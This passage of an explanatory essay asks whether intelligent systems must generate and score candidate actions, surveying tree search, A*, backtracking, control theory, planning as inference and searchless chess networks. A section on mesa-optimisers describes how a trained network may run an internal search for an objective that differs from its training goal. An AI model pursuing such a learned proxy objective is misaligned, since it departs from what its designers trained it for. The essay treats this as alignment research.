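Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. A network trained with search could usually act without it with little loss in performance, except in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. With 625 simulations per action, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, perhaps because errors in the learned model built up. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many of these standard tasks demand little sophisticated reasoning. If so, the 90.3 reflects the tasks researchers use more than how well the method would handle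 difficult new problems. Go is harder, and search during play still mattered there. Some of the strongest recent game programs also use search, including Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human player of the hidden-information game Stratego, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025).

A network's ability to absorb what a search finds has limits, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured in *When Search Teaches Style*. They added a module of tactical rules to the search at its starting position, for Go and for Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. The module promoted moves such as blocking an opponent about to win. They then switched the module off and counted how often the program found a necessary defence:

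| Game | Trained without the module | Trained with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 13.8% | 26.3% |
| Go | 0.6% | 33.8% |

With the module back on, the figures were close to 100 percent, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the design guaranteed this, because the module's scores replaced the network's priors whenever a forced defence existed. The experiment also did not test removing search, since every condition used 32 simulations. Training was fairly short, and a longer run might have taught the network more. The results on unfamiliar patterns of stones are more informative. Training with the module improved defence by 17.3 percentage points on the kinds of pattern the network had trained on, but by only 1.3 points on patterns with a new structure. The argument for necessity is about new problems, where the network's training with the module helped least.

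### Visit counts as the solution to an equation

AlphaZero's designers arrived at their selection rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem that researchers already knew from training policies without search. The problem is to find the probabilities y over moves that maximise

Σ Q(a)y(a) − λ KL(P, y)

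The first term is the average value of playing according to y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the priors P, and λ sets the penalty for departing. This penalty is the "regularisation" in the title. For k legal moves, λ = c√N/(k + N), which shrinks as the simulations accumulate. The exact solution is

y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

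For the three Go moves after nine simulations, λ is 3/12 = 0.25. The solution gives target shares of 43 percent for the corner, 51 percent for the side and 6 percent for the centre. The actual visit shares are 58, 25 and 17 percent, counting one extra visit per move as Grill and colleagues do in their analysis. Only the side move's share is below its target, and the selection rule picks that move next. If the average values stay the same, the targets after 900 simulations are 9, 89 and 1 percent. The search therefore starts close to the proposer's preferences and moves towards the evaluator's.

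Grill and colleagues also built a version of MuZero that uses the exact solution for searching, acting and learning. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than the original with five simulations per action and slightly better with fifty. Counting visits is thus one way to combine priors with values, and a formula can combine them with less noise. The formula still requires evaluation, because the Q values come from looking ahead.

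Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) went further in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* and removed lookahead from training. Their network estimates Q directly for every legal move, and a formula similar to the one above combines those estimates with the current policy. On five board games, including Othello and small-board Go, the program learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods. It still compares moves during training, because the formula needs a score for each one.

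### Changing the objective

Suppose the courier's parcel is the crate of eggs, and she needs the smoothest route instead of the fastest. A* can keep its map, its list and its procedure for exploring. The programmer replaces the minutes on each street with the number of jolts, and discards the old h because it estimated minutes. With h set to zero, A* still finds the smoothest route, since no street can have a negative number of jolts, but the search is slower. If the route through A and C has 5 jolts and the route through B and D has 12, A* now returns the route through A and C, which it previously left unfinished. A*'s generator lists every street leading out of a junction, so it isn't biased towards fast routes as the courier's memory is.

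The new objective has to be a quantity that adds up along the route, and the chance of arriving within 13 minutes doesn't add up that way. A* keeps only the route with the lowest total it has found to each junction, but a route that is slower on average and occasionally very fast may give a better chance of meeting the deadline. For that objective, the programmer would have to change the search procedure as well as the scores.

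Changing AlphaZero's goal can require retraining part of it. If the aim in Go changes from winning to winning by as many points as possible, the rules for legal moves stay the same, and so does the search procedure, apart from rescaling the exploration constant c. The programmer can easily change how the program scores a finished game, and this may be enough near the end, where simulations reach finished games. Earlier in the game, the search relies on v, which estimates who will win and ignores the margin, so v needs retraining.

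The priors also reflect the old objective, because they come from searches that treated a half-point win and a fifty-point win as equally good. Suppose retraining has corrected the values, so that the centre is now worth 0.3 and the other two moves 0. After nine simulations, Grill and colleagues' formula gives the centre 38 percent with the old prior of 0.1, and 80 percent with a prior of 0.6 from a proposer made for the new objective. After 900 simulations, the figures are 90 and 96 percent. A long search can therefore largely correct an outdated proposer, provided it tries the right move at all. With a prior of 0.0001, the exploration term for an untried move is still only 0.003 after 900 simulations, so the search may never try it.

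A search can also fail when it keeps its evaluator but changes its proposer. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which explores every move regardless of its prior, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, trying every available move and taking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the priors with no search. The collapse also occurred when the program used the true simulator instead of its learned model, so the problem was the value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to these estimates being least accurate for moves the policy rarely makes. The test for the equation worked for numbers from any source, but MuZero's evaluator was reliable mainly for the kinds of moves its own proposer suggested.

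## Planning methods that reach a plan without scoring a list of candidates

Generate-and-test, A* and Monte Carlo tree search all produce options that they may later reject. Other planning methods produce far fewer such options, and a few produce none.

### Building the test into the generator

The goal of the four-queens puzzle is to place four queens on a 4 × 4 board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. With one queen in each row, there are 4⁴ = 256 complete placements, and a generate-and-test program would check them all to find the two that work. A *backtracking* program places one queen at a time and checks each new queen against those already on the board. If the queens in the first two rows are in columns 1 and 2, they share a diagonal, so the program rejects that start and skips the 16 complete placements that include it.

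Tesler (2001), in *n-Queens*, a handout for a mathematics course, counts the work this takes. With four queens, 17 boards pass the check, including the empty one, and OEIS's *Number of nodes of the backtrack tree for the n queens problem* lists the same number. The program also tries and rejects 44 other boards, so it makes and checks 60 placements. With eight queens, it makes 15,720 checks, while there are 16,777,216 possible complete placements.

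A programmer can move more of the test into the generator by having the program record which columns and diagonals are under attack and place queens only on free squares. It then makes 16 placements instead of 60, but four of the resulting boards leave no free square in the next row, so the program still has to abandon them.

A simple rule removes the dead ends too. Going row by row, it places queens in the even columns first, then the odd ones, which gives 2, 4, 1, 3 for four queens. This solves the puzzle without rejecting anything, and the rule works for six queens as well (2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5). With eight queens, it puts the second and fifth on the same diagonal. Someone who had only seen the rule work for four and six would need a test to discover this. A generator can do without a test only on problems where somebody has already shown that it works.

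Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Synthesizing Customized Planners from Specifications* (1998), tried to build tests into planning programs automatically. They wrote a general theory of planning and, separately, advice about a particular kind of problem. A program-writing tool called KIDS then combined the two, with some human guidance, into a specialised planner. For rearranging stacks of blocks, one piece of advice was never to move the same block twice in a row. With this advice, the planner could turn a stack of 14 blocks upside down in under a minute, and a stack of 22 in under half an hour. Without it, the planner couldn't manage five blocks in the same time.

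That result shows that the advice is useful, wherever it appears in the program. For a fairer comparison, Srivastava and Kambhampati gave a conventional planner the same advice as the specialised ones, this time to move blocks only onto the table or from the table to their final place. The specialised planners were faster on both sets of problems. On one set, the advice even slowed the conventional planner, perhaps because the planner called a separate function to apply it at every step.

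Srivastava and Kambhampati describe the advice as "folded in" to the planner's code, but the planner still adds an action and then checks it. The first version that KIDS wrote repeated every test on the whole plan each time it added an action. The final version tests only the newest state against the earlier ones, and Srivastava and Kambhampati suspect that this explains most of the speed. The final code also keeps a named function for the advice, which a programmer could replace as long as the new advice also allowed checking one step at a time.

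### Working back from the goal

A planner can also avoid bad options by considering only actions that would bring the goal closer. The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon developed with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, did this with *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation isn't possible yet, the program sets a subgoal of making it possible and applies the same method to that subgoal.

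When a courier has to deliver a parcel from the depot, the difference between her current situation and her goal is distance, which driving reduces. If the van has no fuel, the next difference is the empty tank, so she fills it at a pump. She never considers washing the van or repainting the depot, because neither reduces a difference she has noticed. Only one action fits each difference in this example, so she reaches a complete plan without rejecting anything.

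Planning can involve some evaluation when a problem has more than one way forward. *General Problem Solver*, a short guide to the program, reproduces part of a run in which it turns one logical formula into another. Near the end, the program sets a subgoal, rejects it as no easier than one it already had, and applies a different rule. A few steps later, it obtains (P or Q) and R, then swaps P and Q to reach its target. The program doesn't list complete derivations to compare, but it does propose subgoals and evaluate their difficulty.

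Working backwards saves effort only if the goal narrows the choice of actions. Srivastava and Kambhampati built some planners that worked backwards from the goal and others that worked forwards from the start. When the goal fixed the position of every block, the best backward planner did better, because more moves were possible from the start than were relevant to the goal. When the goal covered only some of the blocks, far more actions seemed relevant than really were. In that case, without advice, the backward planner solved problems with at most three blocks.

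*Partial-order planning* puts off each decision until it is necessary. Suppose the courier has three parcels to collect and deliver. There are 90 ways to order these six errands so that each parcel is collected before it is delivered. A partial-order planner records only that constraint for each parcel and leaves the rest of the order open. Suppose also that one parcel is a crate of eggs and another is a bag of cement, and they mustn't be in the van together. The planner then adds a constraint that the eggs must be delivered before the cement is collected. This leaves 15 possible orders and excludes the other 75 without the planner generating any of them.

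In Srivastava and Kambhampati's general account of planning, a partial plan is a collection of constraints that stands for a whole set of action sequences. The planner tries to extract a solution from the set and, if it can't, splits the set into smaller ones. The courier's planner could equally have put delivering the cement before collecting the eggs, which also leaves 15 orders, and it may have to return to that option if its first choice doesn't lead to a solution. The planner is therefore still testing candidates, but each candidate stands for many plans, most of which it never works out.

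### Calculating the action

Some problems leave nothing to reject at any level. Suppose a van is *x* metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and the driver can shift it by *u* metres. Large corrections are uncomfortable and so is being off centre, so the aim is to minimise

u² + (x + u)²

The slope of this expression with respect to *u* is 2u + 2(x + u), which is zero when u = −x/2. The expression curves upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum. A van two metres off centre should move back one metre, which gives the expression a value of 2. Staying still or moving all the way back would give 4, but the method finds the minimum without evaluating either option.

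The method extends to plans with many steps. Suppose the driver makes several corrections in a row and pays both costs each time. With one correction left, the best choice costs x²/2. If there are two, the first should therefore minimise

u² + (x + u)² + (x + u)²/2

where the last term is the cost of acting well afterwards. The answer is u = −3x/5. With three corrections left the fraction is 8/13, and as the number grows it settles at about 0.618. A van one metre off centre with two corrections left moves 0.6 metres and then 0.2. The total cost is 0.6, and no other pair of corrections does better.

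Engineers call this *linear-quadratic control*. It applies whenever the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the costs are squares like these. For a system with many variables, the same backward calculation produces a table of numbers K for each step, and the best action is u = −Kx.

The action depends on the objective. If discomfort counts three times as much, the single correction changes from −x/2 to −x/4. A designer can swap objectives as easily as in A*, but there is no separate proposer to reuse with the new objective, because the formula for the action is derived from the objective itself. No part of the calculation represents a particular *u* that could be rejected, although one could say that it scores every possible *u* at once, since it proves that none is better.

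However, few problems have this form. If a lorry is parked in the middle of the road, the van can pass safely on the left or on the right, but averaging the two plans would steer it into the lorry. A quadratic objective has only one lowest point, so it can't represent this choice.

### Improving a single plan

Many problems are too complicated to solve with a formula but smooth enough that a plan can be improved in small steps. In *gradient-based trajectory optimisation*, the program starts with one complete plan, usually a poor one, and calculates how much a slight change to each action would improve or worsen the plan. It then adjusts every action slightly in the direction that improves the plan, and repeats the process.

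For the van two metres off centre, the slope of the cost at any correction *u* is 4u + 4. A program that starts at zero and moves against the slope by a tenth of its value each time tries corrections of −0.4, −0.64 and −0.784 metres, approaching −1. This is a slow way to reach a known answer when there is only one action, but it helps with long plans. Finding the slopes for a plan with a thousand actions by making a small change to each would take a thousand simulations. Working backwards through a single simulation gives all thousand slopes and takes only as much computation as a few simulations.

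The program does evaluate something, since the slopes come from the objective. But it has only one plan at a time, and it uses the evaluation to produce the next plan, not to choose between plans. Proposing a plan involves little more than following the slopes. Many versions also check that the new plan improves the objective and take a smaller step if it doesn't, which is a modest form of propose-and-check. A program with small enough fixed steps can omit this check.

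A planner that improves a single plan through small changes can miss a better way around a parked lorry. If the plan starts out passing on the left, it becomes a smoother way of passing on the left, even if the right-hand side has much more room. Small changes can't move the path to the right because every path in between hits the lorry. The usual remedy is to start from several different plans, improve each one, and keep the one with the best score, which again involves scoring a list of candidates, though a short one.

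### Assuming success

In *planning as inference*, one assumes that the reward has arrived and asks which option best explains it, instead of asking how much reward each option would bring. Solway and Botvinick, in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (2012), propose that brains make decisions this way.

Solway and Botvinick use the example of a rat that can press a left lever for food worth 2 or a right lever for food worth 1. They represent the size of a reward as the probability that a yes-or-no event comes out yes, which is 1 for the left lever and 0.75 for the right. They then assume the event came out yes and use Bayes' rule to infer which lever was pressed, instead of following the usual procedure of imagining each press in turn and comparing the numbers. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each lever press in proportion to how well it predicts the yes. If the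 rat starts with no preference, the probability of the left lever rises from 50 to 57 percent.

One pass isn't always enough. If the rat starts with a 90 percent chance of pressing the right lever, the first pass only reduces this to 87 percent. The update can be repeated, assuming the reward again each time, and left becomes more likely than right on the eighth pass.

Repetition also helps when one choice depends on another. Suppose turning left in a maze leads to a second junction with rewards of 4 and 0, and turning right leads to one with rewards of 3 and 2. A rat that hasn't decided on its second turn should expect 2 on the left and 2.5 on the right, so the first pass favours turning right. But each pass makes the better turn at each second junction more likely, which raises the value of going left. Solway and Botvinick prove that the process settles on the best sequence, which here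 is left and then towards the 4.

This still involves scoring. Their equations show that if the rat has no initial preference, the probability of each option given the reward is proportional to the probability of the reward given that option. The usual procedure calculates this second probability for each lever. Inference can handle all the options in parallel, without a separate comparison step, but it still assigns every option a number that depends on its predicted outcome.

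The details of the assumption matter when luck is involved. In a version popular in robotics, which Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial, the probability of success is e raised to the power of the reward. If each minute costs the courier one point, a 12-minute trip succeeds with probability e⁻¹². For her original three routes, this gives

| Route | Average time | Probability of success | Share after assuming success |
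|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 min | e⁻²⁰ | 0.1% |
| Main road | 18 min | about 0.9 × e⁻¹⁵ | 8.2% |
| Bridge | 27 min | about 0.5 × e⁻¹² | 91.7% |

The inference strongly favours the bridge, even though it is the slowest route on average, because a quick trip over the bridge explains success very well. Assuming success therefore amounts to assuming that the bridge was clear. Levine fixes this by letting the inference change only the probabilities of one's own actions, not the odds of a traffic jam. Solway and Botvinick's coding avoids the problem because it preserves averages, so the inference would favour the main road.

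Diffusion planners apply the idea of assuming success to whole plans. A *diffusion model* learns to remove random noise from examples, and is best known for generating images. Diffuser, which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2022, learns from recorded sequences of states and actions. To make a plan, it starts with a sequence of pure noise, fixes the first state at the current state, and gradually removes the noise from the whole sequence together, instead of producing one action after another. A second network estimates how much reward the plan would earn, and Diffuser uses that network's gradient at every stage to adjust the plan towards higher reward.

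Diffuser is an odd case for the exchange test. Its generating and scoring functions are separable, because a designer can replace the scoring network and keep the generating one. But during planning, the two networks alternate on the same unfinished plan, so neither finishes before the other starts.

Other diffusion planners have no second network. They train on recorded sequences, each labelled with the reward it earned, and plan by generating a sequence to match a high reward label. They don't score the result unless the designer adds a step for that. The evaluation takes place earlier, when someone labels the data, so a new objective generally requires new labels and more training. Requesting a higher reward than any in the recordings may produce a plan that only looks successful.

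### Whether partial steps count as candidates

John Wentworth (2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* that many people wrongly picture all search as "babble and prune", which means producing whole solutions and discarding the bad ones. In his example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks at her calendar first, because her free time is scarce, and leaves the choice of shop for later, because shops are everywhere. She then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, which suggests going at the end of the day. She has considered a time and a rough place without comparing two complete trips.

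Wentworth thinks the same is true of A*, which solves many smaller problems of reaching intermediate places. He defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. One judges whether the search worked by evaluating consequences, but the search itself needn't work that way. The grocery trip is weak evidence about how people actually think, because it is only an illustration and he says most of this reasoning is subconscious. It is convincing as a description of a possible method, since partial-order planners work in much the same way.

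*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses how a search narrows a huge number of possibilities to one. A better description of the problem can help. Chess masters remember positions from real games well because they treat groups of pieces as units, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. It can also help to search through something other than solutions. A chess player may look for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them. A researcher who looked inside a system only for complete solutions could miss this kind of search, since a threat is neither a move nor a plan.

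Tesler's figures for eight queens give a rough measure of how far the possibilities can be narrowed before any board is tested. There are about 4.4 billion ways to put eight queens on a chessboard, and 92 of them are solutions. Narrowing 4.4 billion to 92 takes 25.5 halvings. Considering only boards with one queen in each row and column leaves 40,320, which accounts for 16.7 of the halvings. Checking diagonals accounts for the other 8.8.

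In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader replies that something still has to find each partial answer. A computer can show which shops are open at six o'clock, but the reader suggests that it has to go through a list of shops to find them. The reader thinks some babbling (proposing answers and checking them) is necessary unless the answer is already stored. Wentworth answers that babbling is fine for small problems, and that most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones.

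I think the reply saves the claim for several of these methods. The queens program rejects 44 boards, the General Problem Solver rejects a subgoal, and a partial-order planner may have to abandon one ordering for another. In each case, we can identify something the system might have rejected and the result that would have made it do so. But accepting the reply means giving up the idea that candidates are complete plans, or even actions.

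The claim that intelligence requires generating and scoring candidate actions needs limits on what counts as a candidate and what counts as scoring. If every intermediate result is a candidate, and checking it against any condition is scoring, then long division generates and scores options too. So does almost any program with an "if" in it, and no discovery about a system could count against the claim.

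Calculating the van's correction is the hardest case for the reply. Another commenter complains that Wentworth's definition might count matrix inversion, a standard way of calculating the best fit to some data, as search. The same commenter suggests that a person who uses matrix inversion still proposes and evaluates. She recognises the type of problem, recalls the method, decides it will work, and only then applies it. She might have noticed that the problem was too large for the method and looked for another. This seems right about a person who meets the problem for the first time, but she has evaluated a method without comparing any answers.

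A computer that steers a van by calculating −x/2 a hundred times a second has no other method to fall back on, and it couldn't respond if the formula were unsuitable. The engineer who chose the formula may well have considered others, but that testing happened in the past, as with Dennett's beavers. The computer still finds a good action for each new position of the van without comparing alternatives.

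## Controllers and trained policies that act without comparing options

Thermostats, autopilots and most trained neural networks, like the computer that steers a van by calculating −x/2, turn a situation into an action without visibly listing alternatives. Some of them do things that people find very hard.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that writers on AI often call "optimisation" without separating them. A *selection* process can construct any option in a space of possibilities, find out how good it is, and then try another. Only the final output counts, so trying a bad option along the way only wastes time. Generate-and-test and the learning algorithm that adjusts a network's weights are both selection processes.

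A *control* process gets only one path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can sense its target and change course. It can't fly three routes and keep the best, and each turn changes which turns are possible later. Under proportional navigation, a standard rule for homing missiles, the missile measures how fast the direction to the target is changing and turns the same way a few times as fast. If the direction drifts right by 2 degrees a second, a missile that multiplies this rate by 3 turns right at 6 degrees a second. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile is on a collision course and flies straight on. It follows this rule without ever representing a turn that it might reject.

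An observer can still describe the missile as hitting a small target out of a huge number of possible paths, but has to imagine the other paths because the missile never flew them. Demski also thinks a guided missile could track its target with a simple world model and still calculate its course from a formula, so it would have a model and an objective without generating candidate actions.

Selection and control often occur inside each other. A chess program is a controller during a game, since it can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by selection. Engineers usually find good controllers by selection, for example by training a robot's network in a simulator. A* also has to control its search, because exploring each place takes time.

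Demski doubts that the line between selection and control is sharp. He considers defining selection as a process where only the end result matters, and control as one where every step matters. Evolution doesn't fit these definitions, because it is plainly selection but looks more like a process that runs live. He suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that a chess program needs both kinds of analysis.

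### Optimisers and mesa-optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it was. Under this definition, a missile that steers by formula isn't an optimiser either.

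A learning algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights for a network. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and the learning algorithm the *base optimiser*. The two can have different objectives. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to search for red things, and in a maze with blue doors it would navigate skilfully to red objects instead of the doors.

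To estimate when training would produce such a network, they measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can do x bits of searching each time it acts, and spreads the rest over N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

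bits. Suppose P is 400 and f(x) is x². With 4 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 2, which gives 101 bits, barely more than the 100 available without inner search. With 40 kinds, the best choice is x = 20, which gives 20 bits instead of 10, and all of the training goes into building the search.

Variety therefore favours inner search, though Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its weakest assumption is that no policy helps in more than one kind of situation. If each stored skill covered ten of the 40 kinds, N would effectively be 4 again, and the advantage of searching would almost disappear. The size of that advantage therefore depends on what counts as a new problem, which was also the subject of the earlier dispute.

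Hubinger and colleagues also guessed that if a network could learn to play chess well without a search program attached, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) draws a similar line with terms from statistics. *Direct optimisation* works out an answer for the case at hand:

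θ\* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

Here x is the data about the current case, θ is the answer, and "argmin" picks the θ that makes the expression smallest. KL is the same measure of mismatch as in the tree-search formula. It compares q, the distribution the answer describes, with p, a probability model of the case. A direct optimiser repeats this minimisation for every new x.

*Amortised optimisation* does its minimising in advance, over a collection of solved cases:

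φ\* = argmin<sub>φ</sub> E[L(θ\*, f<sub>φ</sub>(x))]

The function f, usually a neural network, has adjustable weights φ. L is the penalty when its answer differs from the known solution θ\*, and E averages that penalty over the solved cases. After training, solving a new case takes only one evaluation of f.

Suppose the van is 1, 2 and 4 metres off centre in the solved cases, and the best corrections are −0.5, −1 and −2 metres. If f is φ times x, the penalty is zero at φ = −0.5, and the learned function correctly gives −1.5 metres for a van 3 metres off centre. But suppose the van can't shift more than 2 metres at a time, a limit that can't be inferred from the solved cases. At 6 metres off centre, the function gives −3 metres, which is impossible, while a direct optimiser given the limit finds −2.

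Millidge stresses that an amortised system handles unfamiliar cases only as well as its learned function generalises. The system also needs solutions to learn from, which a direct optimiser often supplies, as AlphaZero's search does for its network. He notes that an amortised chess player would have to see millions of games, while a program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation. He expects the most capable systems to combine the two approaches.

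### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates.

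The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 test puzzles, only 1.33 percent of which started from a position in its training data. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data reached 2713. To explain the gap between the network's two ratings, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games and programs don't, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. They called the result grandmaster level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" for networks of this kind. Their reasons are that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls.

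The network's input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It also sometimes failed to make progress when it was winning. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 percent, so mate in three had the same value as mate in five, and the network could switch between plans without finishing either. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead, choose among the network's top five moves when all of them scored above 99 percent.

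A more basic problem with this example is that the player does compare options. It lists every legal move, gets the network's score for each one, and plays the highest-scoring move. It builds no tree, and its candidates are only one move long. A better example of acting without comparison is a variant trained to name Stockfish's preferred move directly. In tests with small networks, it solved 65.7 percent of puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent for the version that scores moves. Scoring provides far more training data, since every legal move has a value but only one is the preferred move. A comparison with equal amounts of data indicated that this explained most of the difference.

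Later networks play well from a single evaluation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained one on games in which an AlphaZero-style program had played itself with search. Playing whichever move the network ranked first, it was rated 2347, above the 2299 of Ruoss and colleagues' largest player, with a thirtieth of the computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared two ways of using a newer network:

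| How the program chooses | Rating | Puzzles solved | Evaluations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 2374 | 93.5% | 1 |
| Best value after each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | about 20 |

A 92-point lead means taking about 63 percent of the points in a match, so comparing moves still helps. A deeper search helps much more. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an earlier network from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source successor to AlphaZero, was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 simulations per move.

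This gap might exist partly because the networks learned to imitate a search rather than to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues tested this by training a Leela network further on games it played against itself, using one evaluation per move. Its score rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent on puzzles and from 77 to 81 percent on mates in four, but its rating hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost roughly 260 rating points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a network plays whole games.

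A single network evaluation handles most of the unfamiliar positions in a chess game well, so a new problem does not always require an explicit comparison of options. Hubinger and colleagues' guess could still be right, because it was about what happens inside the network, and other researchers have found signs of lookahead inside Leela's network.

### A number for every action

A network that selects a move directly still outputs a number for every possible move, and the program plays the move with the largest number. In one common form of training, these numbers are mathematically equivalent to scores.

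*Entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π)

where π(a) is the probability of action a and Q(a) is the total future reward to expect after it. In problems with several steps, Q includes later bonuses too. H is the entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α, unrelated to the α in the tree-search formula, sets how much the training rewards keeping options open. At the maximum, Q(a) − α log π(a) has to be the same for every action, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would help. It follows that

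π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α)

with the sum running over all actions b.

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and α is 0.5. Dividing each value by α and exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying the logarithm of each probability by α gives −0.204, −0.704 and −1.204, and adding 1.204 to each restores the original values. But the 1.204 can't be worked out from the probabilities alone, because actions worth 11, 10.5 and 10 lead to the same policy. For a given α, the scores and the policy therefore determine each other, except for a constant added to every score.

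The algebra works for any policy that gives each action some probability, so it doesn't show that every such policy evaluates its options. Suppose the courier's colleague, purely from habit, takes the main road on 66.5 percent of mornings, the ring road on 24.5 percent and the bridge on 9 percent. The algebra assigns his routes scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 too, but these only describe his behaviour as if he compared routes.

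The missing constant helps to distinguish predictions from preferences. When Ruoss and colleagues' network gives a move 70 percent, that number is an estimate of the chance of winning. Adding 10 points to every estimate would leave the choice of move unchanged but make the estimates inaccurate. The numbers behind a policy have no overall level that could be right or wrong.

The network's numbers predict consequences if it learned from results or from a search's estimates of results, but they predict an expert's choices if it learned from those choices. When two moves tied for best, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily as the correct answer. If such a rule always favoured the same kind of move, a network trained to imitate these answers would learn to give that move nearly all the probability, even though both moves had equal consequences.

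Like AlphaZero's, Leela's network has two outputs, a policy trained to imitate search and a value that predicts the game's result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranks first partway through the network's computation but not in the final policy. In 97.0 percent of them, the value output is higher after the correct move than after the policy's top choice. This percentage isn't typical of the network's play, because the puzzles were chosen from those the policy got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues also found that a search would put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the policy had failed to match its training target. Still, the puzzles show that a network's policy can favor a move that its value output rates below another.

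A network that predicts a result for every action at once, followed by a rule that picks the action with the highest prediction, does evaluate candidates. The network's fixed list of outputs supplies those candidates. Such a list is enough for chess, with its few dozen legal moves, but not for problems where nobody can list the useful actions in advance. A new objective would also require retraining the network, and only the list could be reused.

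### Whether earlier trials count

Defenders of the account can extend Dennett's point about beavers to these systems and reply that the comparison happened earlier, when engineers tried out guidance rules or the policy tried out moves during training.

Reinforcement learning does depend on both generating actions and scoring them. Miłosz and colleagues note that training can credit only the moves that the network samples, so a good move whose probability has fallen to zero can no longer be reinforced. When they trained a network without anything to keep its choices varied, it ended up playing a single opening line. Their best version mostly learned to solve puzzles it had nearly solved before. The correct move already ranked second in 71 percent of the original network's failures, and further training did not fix any failure in which that move's probability had been below about 5 percent.

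But the network carried out every one of those trials by making a move in a game, and the score came afterwards. Similarly, an organism lives before it either leaves offspring or doesn't. The original claim was that an intelligent system compares candidate actions before acting. This defence changes the claim to say that something acted many times and kept what worked, which describes Dennett's Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures. Anyone arguing that comparison is necessary still has to explain why an intelligent system must do more than these creatures do.

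A defender could reasonably say that practice games in chess are closer to rehearsal than to action, because they are harmless and use only computing time. The same argument doesn't work for evolution, whose failed trials were real organisms that died or had no offspring.

Ruoss and colleagues' network suits the defence better, because Stockfish scored moves by looking ahead, without anyone having to play them. The comparison did come before action, but a different program made it, for other positions, before the game began. When the network meets a position that Stockfish never scored, it applies a rule learned from those earlier comparisons, without any comparison of the moves available in the new position.

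The defence also applies to objects that are not intelligent. A designer searched through possible bottle caps before choosing one, so if past comparison is enough, a bottle cap meets the requirement as well as the chess network does. The requirement then no longer distinguishes intelligent systems from well-made objects.

### Whether training favours an inner search

Even if earlier trials don't support the account, a comparison inside the network might. Hubinger and colleagues give a second reason to expect such a comparison, besides the variety of situations. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a compact substitute for a complicated policy. A list of every turn through a long maze takes a lot of space, while a procedure for solving any maze is short. A learning algorithm that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver after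 seeing only one maze.

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes this. Vendrov argues that human programmers favour short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, instead makes repeated small changes to a network's weights to improve its performance within a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 steps in sequence. Any search has to fit within those steps. If judging one position takes ten steps, the network can judge only five in a row, although it may judge several side by side. It might do better to use all 50 steps to improve its first guess.

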